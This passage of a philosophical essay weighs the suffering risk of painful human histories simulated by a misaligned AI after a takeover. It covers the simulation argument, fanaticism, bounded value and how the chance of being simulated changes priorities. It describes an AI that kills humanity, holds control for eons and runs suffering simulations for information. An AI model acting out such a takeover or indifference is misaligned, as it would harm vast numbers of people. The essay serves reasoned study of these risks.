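On the other side, fanaticism makes decisions depend on whatever we understand least. In the earlier example, almost all of the 90 million expected histories came from a one-in-11,000 chance of a trillion. Ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000 would reduce the expected number to about 9,000, but moving the cutoff to one in 12,000 would leave it at 90 million. A rule that gives such different answers for such similar cutoffs isn't much better than fanaticism.

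The simulation argument differs from the stranger's threat because the worry about painful simulations doesn't depend on a tiny probability. The worked example gave them a chance of 0.9%. Tiny probabilities come in when someone claims that there would be enough simulations to outweigh 10^58 lives. If each tenfold increase in the number of histories cuts the probability by more than a factor of ten, small numbers of histories contribute most to the expected suffering, and otherwise large numbers do. An AI that needs only a reliable answer has little reason to keep running simulations once it has one, so the probabilities should probably fall quickly beyond the range where more runs are useful.

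Fanaticism also doesn't favour the simulations in particular. A commenter on Bostrom's estimate mentions an upper limit of about 10^120 operations, set by the accelerating expansion of the universe. At 10^27 operations per life, that would allow 10^93 happy lives. If we let the most extreme cases decide, classical utilitarians should give even more weight to a tiny chance of those lives than to the simulated histories.

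In *AAAI*, Beckers compares the worry that an AI might cause extreme suffering to humans with the worry that humans might cause extreme suffering to an AI. In each case, the argument is that the possibility deserves serious attention even if it is very unlikely. Beckers thinks both worries depend on problematic philosophy. They can also conflict, because locking down an AI to protect people might make it suffer. We can't decide what to do by multiplying each small probability by a huge amount of suffering unless we can also compare the probabilities.

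Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, challenges the idea that most of the expected impact of our actions comes from the very distant future. His main objection is that we may be in a simulation.

### What if value has a limit?

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to say that good and bad outcomes have a maximum size. For instance, the badness of *N* miserable lives might be

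*N*/(*N* + 10^12),

which gets closer and closer to 1 but never reaches it. A million human histories contain 10^17 lives and score 0.99999. A trillion histories are hardly any worse. The expected badness is then close to the probability of having any large number of painful histories at all, so the enormous uncertainty about how many the AI would run stops mattering.

These limits make the simulations look much more important relative to the lost future. If a good human future also has a maximum value of 1, and there is a 10% chance that a takeover prevents it, the expected loss is 0.1. With the earlier inputs, the expected badness of the simulations is about 0.009, or 9% of that loss. Without the limits, it was more than forty orders of magnitude smaller than the loss. If the worst outcome were more than about 11 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the simulations would be the greater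 expected harm.

That result depends on where the limit begins to apply. If the formula used 10^20 instead of 10^12, a million histories would score only 0.001, and their expected badness would be about 0.00001. There is no obvious reason to choose either number.

The formula also has the ugly implication that once the AI has run a million painful histories, running another trillion would make the world only negligibly worse, even though the people in them would suffer as much as those in the first million. Suffering elsewhere would count toward the limit too, so if distant aliens have already simulated billions of painful histories, preventing a few million here achieves almost nothing. Someone could count only the suffering they can affect, but then an outcome's badness would depend on who was judging it.

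### Would the human future last long enough?

The figure of 10^58 also assumes that humanity survives for a very long time. Sittler (2018) built a simple mathematical model to make explicit the empirical assumptions behind the claim that the very long-term future should be our overwhelming priority. The separate, even simpler calculation below shows how much one such assumption matters.

Suppose each century has a value of *v* and the chance of extinction in every century is *r*. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the expected value of the future is

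*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 10%, humanity can expect nine more centuries. With ten billion lives per century, that is 9 × 10^10 lives, slightly fewer than in a single simulated human history. Removing all of this century's risk would add just one century to the expected total, because the risk would return to 10% in the next.

Humanity would have an even chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk were no more than about one in 14 million per century. The risk could be that low if people spread to many stars, where a single disaster couldn't reach them all, or if a friendly superintelligence protected them. But if disasters remain common, there is less future to lose, while the simulations remain possible. By the earlier estimate, an AI could simulate a million human histories in two minutes with the energy of one star, so it wouldn't need to survive for long to do enormous harm.

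The first premise of the argument about simulated histories is that a misaligned AI could keep control for millions or billions of years. If that AI could protect its paperclips, an AI that shared human values could presumably protect people for just as long. Someone who accepts the premise therefore has less reason to dismiss a long and happy human future.

Whether the human future would be good is also uncertain. Suppose there is a 51% chance of the equivalent of 10^58 happy lives on balance and a 49% chance of the same amount of misery. The expected value is then 2 × 10^56 happy lives. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be 2 × 10^56 miserable lives. Nobody can estimate the balance of the next billion years to within two percentage points, so the expected value could be an enormous good or an enormous harm. One commenter on Bostrom's estimate says that such arguments have moved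 their sense of cosmic importance up and down by about 60 orders of magnitude.

People sometimes respond that humanity should survive so that later generations can learn whether settling space would do good or cause terrible suffering, and then decide whether to go. Tomasik doubts that they would choose well. He expects that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. He may be right about most people, but those who objected would at least still have a choice. A misaligned AI that had taken over would have no reason to stop its simulations, even if it had evidence that they were painful.

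## If such simulations are common, are we in one, and does that weaken the argument?

People in a faithful ancestor simulation would believe their world is the real one, just as we do. If an AI ran a million such histories, each with as many people as the original, only about one person in a million would be right about this. So anyone who expects many simulated histories has to consider whether they live in one. The answer affects what they should do, because people inside a simulation probably can't stop the AI that runs it.

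### What is the simulation argument?

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, when it could run ancestor simulations.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of them.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three possibilities in his simulation argument is true. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a figure from him of about 20% for the chance that we live in a simulation.

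The reasoning starts with a fraction. Let *f* be the share of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage and *n* the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. For every real history there are then *fn* simulated ones. If all histories contain the same number of people, the share of people like us who live in simulations is

*fn*/(*fn* + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage and each of those runs a million simulations, *fn* is 1,000 and the share is 99.9%. The share is small only if *fn* is small, which requires either that very few civilisations reach that stage (the first alternative) or that the ones that reach it run very few simulations (the second).

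The number of people in each history cancels out only if the simulators' own past was typical. Suppose they simulate only their own ancestors, and had a thousandth as many ancestors as the average civilisation. Then 1,000 simulated histories contain only as many people as one average real history, and the share of people who are simulated drops to a half.

The argument needs a principle of dividing belief evenly to get from the share of people who are simulated to a belief about ourselves. If a fraction *x* of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your probability of being in a simulation should be *x*. The principle looks sensible in simple cases. If 1,000 people wake up in identical windowless rooms, 999 of them in Norway and one in Peru, each should be 99.9% confident of being in Norway.

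This argument depends on a large number of simulated histories, which the case for worrying about painful histories provides. The earlier worked example gave an expected 9,000 histories with sentient people. If each real civilisation led to that many on average, the simulated share would be 9,000/9,001, or about 99.99%.

But someone can expect thousands of sentient simulated histories for every real one, on average, and still think that they probably live in base reality. The example included a 0.3 chance that simulated people are sentient, and if they are sentient in one civilisation's simulations, they probably are in all of them. Suppose one civilisation in ten loses control to a misaligned AI, and three in ten of those AIs run a million histories. There would then be 30,000 simulated histories for every real one, with a 30% chance that anyone in them feels anything. Since you do feel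 things, your chance of living in a simulation is about 30%. If takeovers and the decision to simulate also go the same way everywhere, the chance falls to 0.9%.

Some philosophers would reject those lower figures because they hold that your existence is evidence for worlds that contain more people like you. On that view, both figures go back above 99.9%.

### What changes if the simulators are misaligned AIs?

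Human extinction doesn't rule out simulations of humans, because a misaligned AI could kill everyone and then run the histories itself. To rule them out, Bostrom's first alternative would have to include the AI's extinction as well as ours. The second alternative also loses some of its support. People often defend it by saying that an advanced civilisation would find ancestor simulations cruel and ban them, but an indifferent AI wouldn't object to the cruelty. It would refrain only if it didn't need the information or could get it with fewer resources.

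Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, also drop the assumption that our simulators would be our descendants. They point out that people make computer games full of dragons, which never existed. An alien AI testing different starting conditions for evolution could likewise simulate humans without ever having met any. In their version of the argument, either we live in a simulation or almost nothing in the universe creates simulations.

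We are no less likely to be in an alien AI's simulation even if most of the species it simulates look nothing like us. If the AI simulates species roughly in proportion to how often they arise in reality, the ratio of simulated to real humans is about the same as for every other species.

However, an AI might hesitate to run simulations because it might be in one itself. When a simulated civilisation starts its own simulations, its simulators have to provide more computing, so they may switch it off. Greene argues that this risk gives anyone deciding whether to create simulations a reason not to, and gives us a reason to believe that our world is real. A misaligned AI could follow the same reasoning, since it can't pursue its goals once it has been switched off. This would support Bostrom's second alternative without relying on anyone's morals. Turchin and colleagues reply that some civilisations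 would accept the risk, and in a large universe a few reckless ones could run many simulations.

If we live in a simulation, then simulated beings can feel pain, because we do. That would make one premise of the case for worrying about simulated suffering true.

### Would only an indifferent host simulate us?

Turchin and colleagues argue that if we are in a simulation, whoever runs it is probably indifferent or cruel. Their reason is that children die of cancer in our world, which a benevolent AI wouldn't recreate.

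Some people argue that the suffering in our world is evidence that nobody is simulating it, because they expect future AIs to be too kind to do so. Turchin and colleagues accept that kindness would reduce the number of simulations, but think enough might remain for us to probably be in one. They suggest that our chance of living in a simulation might fall from 99.999% to 99.9%, which means from about 100,000 simulated worlds for each real one to about 1,000.

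Suppose that for every real world, benevolent hosts run 100 simulations and indifferent hosts run 10. Suppose also that suffering like ours occurs in the real world, in all 10 of the indifferent hosts' simulations, and in only one of the benevolent hosts' 100. Indifferent hosts would then run 10 of the 12 worlds that match what we see, so we would have an 83% chance of being in one of their simulations.

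Now suppose indifferent hosts run only one simulation for every ten real worlds. The matching worlds are then in the ratio 1 real to 1 benevolent to 0.1 indifferent, so the chance that we have an indifferent host is under 5%. The suffering we see is evidence against most of the benevolent hosts, but it doesn't show that indifferent ones are common. That depends on how many histories a misaligned AI runs, which is the question we started with.

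Kind hosts might also have reasons to simulate a world like ours. Turchin and colleagues mention an AI that replays history to resurrect the dead, and one that switches off people's experience during intense pain and leaves them with a false memory of it. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests a civilisation that wants to see how others approach philosophy, and adds that much of the suffering we hear about might not be real. Another commenter, who has chronic pain, replies that their own suffering must be real even if the Andromeda galaxy is fake. Their pain is good evidence for them but weaker evidence for everyone else. But if most of the suffering in our world could be fake, so could most of the suffering in other simulated worlds, and there is less reason to think of them as an s-risk.

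Indifferent hosts could be humans as well as misaligned AIs. Humans might run painful histories out of laziness or curiosity, especially if they doubted that the simulated people could feel.

### Is our world a paperclip maximiser's survey?

In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin ask the AI they think is simulating our world to keep the simulation running. In *Our Reality*, they had already argued that this AI exists. On their account, it runs simulations to learn what rivals it may meet, and our world is one of them, run to see what superintelligence humans build.

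They offer many observations as support. We live shortly before the likely arrival of superintelligence, which would be a strange coincidence if we could have lived at any time in a long future. We see no aliens, who might have stopped us from building a paperclip maximiser. We seem to be racing to build one, and the AI needs more samples of reckless species than of careful ones. Nobody has spared us pandemics or genocides, and history lacks the satisfying plot it might have if someone had made it for entertainment.

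Most of these observations would be just as likely in base reality. Every real civilisation that builds a superintelligence has a generation that lives shortly before it is built, and some of its members will write essays about it. A reckless species with no alien neighbours would behave as we do whether or not anyone was simulating it. An observation is evidence that we are in a survey only if it is more common in surveys than in reality, and an AI that wants accurate results will try to make its surveys match reality.

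The coincidence of timing would be evidence if we could as easily have been people living millions of years from now. But those people may know for certain whether they live in a simulation, in which case they aren't in our position. Turchin and colleagues make a similar point about people who work on preventing global catastrophes, of whom they think there are roughly 1,000. Being one of so few would be surprising, and might suggest a simulation that focuses on them, only if far more people think about the simulation argument, but the two groups overlap.

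*Our Reality* also counts the complexity of the world as support, because an accurate model would need it, and the simplicity of physical laws as support, because simple laws take less computing. The essay admits that the second point conflicts with the first. Evidence does little to support a hypothesis if the opposite evidence would have supported it too.

The essay's predictions are hard to test. It predicts that the simulation will end or restart once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they will never build one, but nobody inside could report that. It also predicts that glitches will be harder to notice for someone who works at OpenAI than for someone at a malaria charity, but the theory would also fit if neither noticed any.

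One commenter objects that an AI that shares its makers' values and settles space would also want to know about rivals, so we can't infer from this motive that our simulator is misaligned. The essay itself raises the possibility that efficient simulations contain no conscious observers. The essay gives a reason why someone might simulate us, but hardly any evidence that anyone does.

### How would being in a simulation change our priorities?

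In his essay on future fanaticism, Tomasik compares helping beings alive now with shaping the far future. One of his examples of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects are born and suffer. His example of far-future work is spreading the idea that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong.

Let *L* be the value of shaping the far future for someone in base reality, *S* the value of helping now, and *N* the number of simulated copies of our situation for each real one. Tomasik expects most simulations to be short, because an AI can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one. Simulating a civilisation that spread across a galaxy might take a galaxy of computers. He therefore assumes that shaping the far future achieves something only in base reality, whereas helping now works in every copy.

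We can count the copies in two ways. If you think of yourself as one person who doesn't know where they are, your chance of being in base reality is 1/(*N* + 1). The expected value of shaping the future is then *L*/(*N* + 1), and the value of helping now is still *S*. Alternatively, if all the copies reason alike, you can think of yourself as choosing for all of them. Shaping the future then achieves *L* once, while helping now achieves *S* in each of *N* + 1 places. Either way, the ratio falls from *L*/*S* to

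*L*/(*S*(*N* + 1)).

Suppose shaping the future would be worth a trillion times as much as helping now if there were no simulations. With a million copies, shaping the future is worth about a million times as much. With a trillion copies, the two are about equal, and with 10^15, helping now is worth about a thousand times as much as shaping the future. We can either divide *L* by *N* + 1 or multiply *S* by it, but doing both would count the copies twice.

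This limits how many painful histories anyone can expect to prevent. Suppose a misaligned AI would run *N* histories like ours, and someone in base reality could certainly prevent it. A person who can't tell which history they are in has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being in base reality, so on average they prevent *N*/(*N* + 1) histories, which is always less than one. The number of runs dominated the earlier estimates of total suffering, but whether the AI would have run a million or a trillion makes almost no difference to how much suffering a person can expect to prevent.

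The total amount of suffering is unchanged. What falls is the chance that we are among the few who could do something about it.

The discount is also much smaller for animals. An animal can't wonder whether to stop a misaligned AI, so simulations that contain only animals don't reduce our chance of being in base reality. In an earlier example, one planet in a billion produced a technological species, and the AI ran 10^11 evolutionary histories to measure that rate. Only about 100 of those histories would contain anyone in a position like ours. If there were no other simulations, our chance of being in base reality would be about one in 101, and preventing the AI from running those histories would spare, on average, about a billion histories of animal life.

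### Does a bigger future still matter more?

If simulations take up a fixed share of the future, a bigger future also contains more copies of us. Let *A* be the total amount of experience in the average civilisation's future, *E* the amount on Earth over the next century or two, and *F* the share of *A* that consists of simulated planets at about our stage. The number of copies is then

*N* = *FA*/*E*.

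Tomasik uses two more quantities. *T* is how much more a unit of future experience matters than a unit of present experience, because digital minds might feel more intensely and be easier to help. *D* is a discount for how much harder it is to influence the far future. Without simulations, shaping the future is worth *TDA*/*E* times as much as helping now. Dividing that by *N* + 1 gives

*TD*/(*F* + *E*/*A*).

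As the future gets bigger, *E*/*A* shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches *TD*/*F*, which doesn't depend on the size of the future.

Tomasik sets *D* at 10^−3. He might be 75% confident that an action would reduce the number of wild animals in the short run, but only about 53% confident that a far-future project would do more good than harm, and later generations may undo its effects. He sets *T* at 10^4, in case 0.01% of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets *F* at 10^−6, assuming that 0.01% of future experience occurs in ancestor simulations and that 1% of those simulations cover a period like ours.

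| Size of the future compared with the near term (*A*/*E*) | Ratio without simulations | Copies of our situation | Ratio with simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 1 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^6 | 10^7 |
| 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^14 | 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^24 | 10^7 |

With these inputs, shaping the future is still about ten million times as valuable as helping now. Tomasik calls his figures rough and says other inputs could reverse the result. He thinks *T* would be closer to 1 if most simulations were for scientific or historical research. With *T* at 1, shaping the future would be about 1,000 times as valuable as helping now. If *F* were also 1%, helping now would be ten times as valuable as shaping the future.

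But misaligned AIs that simulate histories only for information probably wouldn't devote a fixed share of their resources to it. By the earlier formula, an AI with 10^22 times the resources would run only 10^11 times as many histories. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the AI's resources, the ratio still rises by a factor of 10^11, though this is less than it would rise without simulations.

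For example, Bostrom thinks the future could contain 10^58 lives, about 10^48 times the number of people alive now. If *D* is 10^−3 and *T* is 1, then without simulations, shaping the future is worth 10^45 times as much as helping now. An AI with 10^22 stars would find about 2 × 10^21 human histories worth running. If there were that many simulated copies of our situation for each real one, the ratio would still be about 5 × 10^23.

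Tomasik considers whether simulators might run out of interesting histories and turn to other things. He replies that a few civilisations would value ancestor simulations for their own sake, however much computing they had, so he doubts that *F* could be much below 10^−15 or 10^−20. At 10^−20, with his other inputs, the ratio would level off at 10^21. That limit depends on there being people or AIs who enjoy replaying history, which an indifferent AI would not.

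He also answers the objection that some simulations might last a very long time. Suppose a civilisation runs two simulated futures, each a fifth as big as its own. Efforts to shape the future would then have some effect in those simulations too. But a civilisation can't simulate more experience than its computers can produce, so across all civilisations, simulated futures could at most roughly double the total amount of future experience.

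### Should we divide our beliefs evenly?

*Are You a Sim?* argues against the principle behind the simulation argument. If you have specific information about whether you belong to a group, you should rely on that and ignore the proportion of people who belong to it. For example, most people alive today live in Asia, but someone looking out of a window at the Eiffel Tower shouldn't conclude that they probably live in Asia.

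It is hard to find information that would show we live in base reality. Suppose you have a scar on your left thumb, and you expect future historians to simulate this century without knowing about it. Nobody in those simulations will have exactly your experiences, so you seem to know that you are the real person with the scar. But simulated people have scars too, and they could use the same argument to reach a false conclusion.

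A better approach is to compare whole pictures of the world before looking at the details. If a universe has one real planet and nine similar simulated ones, there is no reason in advance to expect your scar on the real planet rather than on any particular simulated one. So after you see the scar on your thumb, the chance that you live on the real planet is still only 10%.

This version needs a judgement about which possibilities were equally likely to begin with, and that gets harder as the simulated worlds become less like ours. If we plan to simulate only cheerful people with tails, it isn't obvious how likely somebody else is to plan to simulate gloomy people without tails. Rules for spreading belief evenly can also give different answers to the same question. If all you know about a square garden is that its sides are under 10 metres, you might say there is a 50% chance that they are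 under 5 metres. But sides under 5 metres mean an area under 25 square metres, out of a possible 100, which suggests a 25% chance.

Turchin and colleagues also consider counting copies unequally, weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. If a simulated brain used a millionth of the energy of a real one, a billion simulations would count as much as 1,000 real worlds. The chance of living in a simulation would still be 99.9%, but with only 1,000 simulations it would be about 0.1%.

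Running simulations ourselves wouldn't settle the matter either. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are much more likely to live in a simulation than in base reality, but rejects the common belief that discovering many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make this more likely. Running them could even make it less likely. Suppose there are ten simulated civilisations for each real one. Half of the real ones go on to run simulations, but only 1% of the simulated ones do, because simulators stop nearly all of them before they get that far. Before we run any, our chance of being real is 1 in 11, or 9%. Once we do, it rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

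### Can simulated evidence tell us about the simulators?

We think detailed simulations are possible because of what we have learned from studying computers, brains and stars. If our world is a simulation, the computers, brains and stars in base reality may be nothing like ours. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* discusses the objection that this undermines the simulation argument.

One reply is that we reach the same conclusion either way. If our evidence is misleading, that is probably because we live in a simulation. If it isn't, simulations are feasible and the argument still holds. But our evidence could mislead us in other ways. For example, we might be wrong about how much computing a mind needs. And if we live in base reality, good reasoning from that fact can't lead to the conclusion that we live in a simulation. At most, it can show that we should be less sure we live in base reality.

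Turchin and colleagues defend the argument by comparing it to a dream in which an alien who seems to know everything tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is right, and if it isn't, you are dreaming it, so you can conclude that you are dreaming without trusting anything else in the dream. The example works because an all-knowing alien is strange enough to need explaining, while ordinary evidence about computer chips is not. Someone who found that such evidence led to an incredible conclusion might reasonably decide that they had misjudged what future computers will do.

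This objection is weaker for the paperclip AI's survey than for simulations in general. An AI that wants to learn about real species has to give its simulated worlds roughly the right physics, so the people inside would learn something true about base reality. But this reply works only if our simulators want accurate results, and we can't check that from inside a simulation.

### Should the copies' choices count together?

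The two ways of counting copies can give different results, but only when we don't know *N*. Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody simulates worlds like ours and a 1% chance that there are 10^24 copies. If you think of yourself as a single person, you have about a 99% chance of being in base reality, so the value of shaping the future hardly falls. In the last row of the table, the ratio would stay close to 10^31.

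If you are choosing for all the copies, the expected number of copies is 10^22, and the ratio falls to about 10^9. Tomasik prefers this way of counting, which is why he thinks even a small chance of many simulations matters. He uses it to answer people who say we should act as if we were in base reality because our choices matter most there. The small short-term help each copy gives could add up to an astronomical amount of good across all the copies.

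Whether to count this way is the same decision theory question that came up for acausal cooperation. Your decision to help a neighbour doesn't cause your copies to help theirs, so someone who counts only what their choice causes would ignore the copies' good deeds. For them, the simulation argument would make the far future less important only to the extent that they believed it. The copies also may not all be alike. A simulated version of you that has slept badly or read a different book might choose differently.

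Some people also doubt that a thousand identical copies of an experience matter a thousand times as much as one. On that view, helping the same person in a thousand identical simulations would achieve little more than helping them once. Tomasik replies with Bostrom's argument that every possible human experience probably already occurs somewhere in an infinite universe, so if duplicates didn't matter, nothing we did to cause or prevent pain would matter either. He also expects most simulations to differ in small ways, since an AI would learn little by running exactly the same history twice.

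Helping now by reducing the number of wild animals might also reduce the computing each simulated Earth takes, and the simulators could use the savings to run more Earths. Tomasik thinks this is a serious worry, but that much of the computing might go to weather, soil and oceans, and that simulators who only want information might not need more runs. Some improvements, such as killing farm animals less painfully, avoid the problem because they would hardly change how much computing our world takes.

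### Are the simulations too coarse to contain us?

A commenter on *Our Reality* argues that an AI that only wants to know what kind of superintelligence humans would build could save computing by running simplified models, perhaps with nobody conscious in them. Engineers similarly simulate cars and aeroplanes without modelling every molecule. If nobody in the simulations is conscious, then because we are conscious, we would live in base reality even if there were trillions of simulated histories. But then the simulations would contain no suffering, and there would be no reason to prevent them.

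Others in the same discussion reply that a simulation could leave out a lot without our noticing. A tree in a dream can fool us even though our brain hasn't filled in every leaf. The AI could use Bostrom's shortcut and add fine detail only where somebody looked. One sceptic answers that games and dreams become inconsistent when we look closely, but physics so far has not. Another would expect simulators to choose physics that was easier to compute than ours. These are reasons to doubt that we live in a simulation that uses little computation, but they don't count against one detailed enough to get the physics right.

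An AI that varied the detail within a simulation might fully simulate only you, or only the people at one party, and represent everyone else through news reports and voices on the phone. Tomasik thinks simulations that leave out wild animals might be 5 or 20 times as common as those that include them, though he stresses how hard this is to estimate. Turning a lawn into gravel would help no insects in a simulation without wild animals. If there were 20 such simulations for every one with wild animals, it would help insects in only 1 of every 21.
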